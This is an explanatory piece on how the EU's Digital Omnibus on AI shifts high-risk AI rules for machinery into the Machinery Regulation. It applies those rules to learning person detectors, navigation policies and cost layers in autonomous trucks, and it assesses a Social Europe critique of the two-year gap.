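The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied its high-risk requirements directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI systems in machinery, including the rule that classifies them.

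The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for them exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can obtain a presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards under the AI Act.

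An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) link the classification to both safety relevance and third-party assessment. A person detector that learns and falls under Part A would therefore normally be high-risk.

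A learned navigation policy is harder to classify. According to the Omnibus, systems used solely for performance optimisation or automation do not fulfil a safety function. But its definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* cites the draft guidelines' example of software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance. Although the software's purpose is efficiency, it can count as a safety component because a failure could start a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

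By the same reasoning, a policy designed to shorten trips could count as a safety component, since its failure could cause a truck to hit someone. Even so, the policy would normally not be high-risk, because a truck without a self-evolving safety function needs no third-party assessment. Whether it is high-risk is less clear if the truck also has a learning detector, since a notified body then has to assess part of the same product.

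The AI Act also requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn. In these loops, which Article 15 covers, biased outputs influence the data that the system later learns from. A cost layer can create one if it mistakenly assigns a high cost to an aisle, because trucks then avoid the aisle and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. The Commission must reflect Article 15, among other provisions, in Annex III, but the resulting requirements will bind a truck's cost layer only if the layer is part of a high-risk system.

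Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission does not have to carry this article over, so the main rule for trucks remains the Machinery Regulation's own exception for foreseen or planned changes. That exception does not explicitly require the same documentation, but a manufacturer without it would struggle to prove what it had planned.

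Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the Omnibus for leaving AI safety functions in machinery without equivalent rules for two years. Its hypothetical example is an AI braking system on a forklift that fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. The article correctly argues that standards cannot replace binding duties on data quality and incident reporting, but it goes too far in claiming that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Section 1.2.1 requires self-evolving safety systems to record decision data, and Part A requires independent assessment.

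The two-year gap is also partly due to a general delay. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in products from August 2027 to August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed under the Act. Machinery will fall behind other products only if the Commission misses its deadline or adds weaker requirements.
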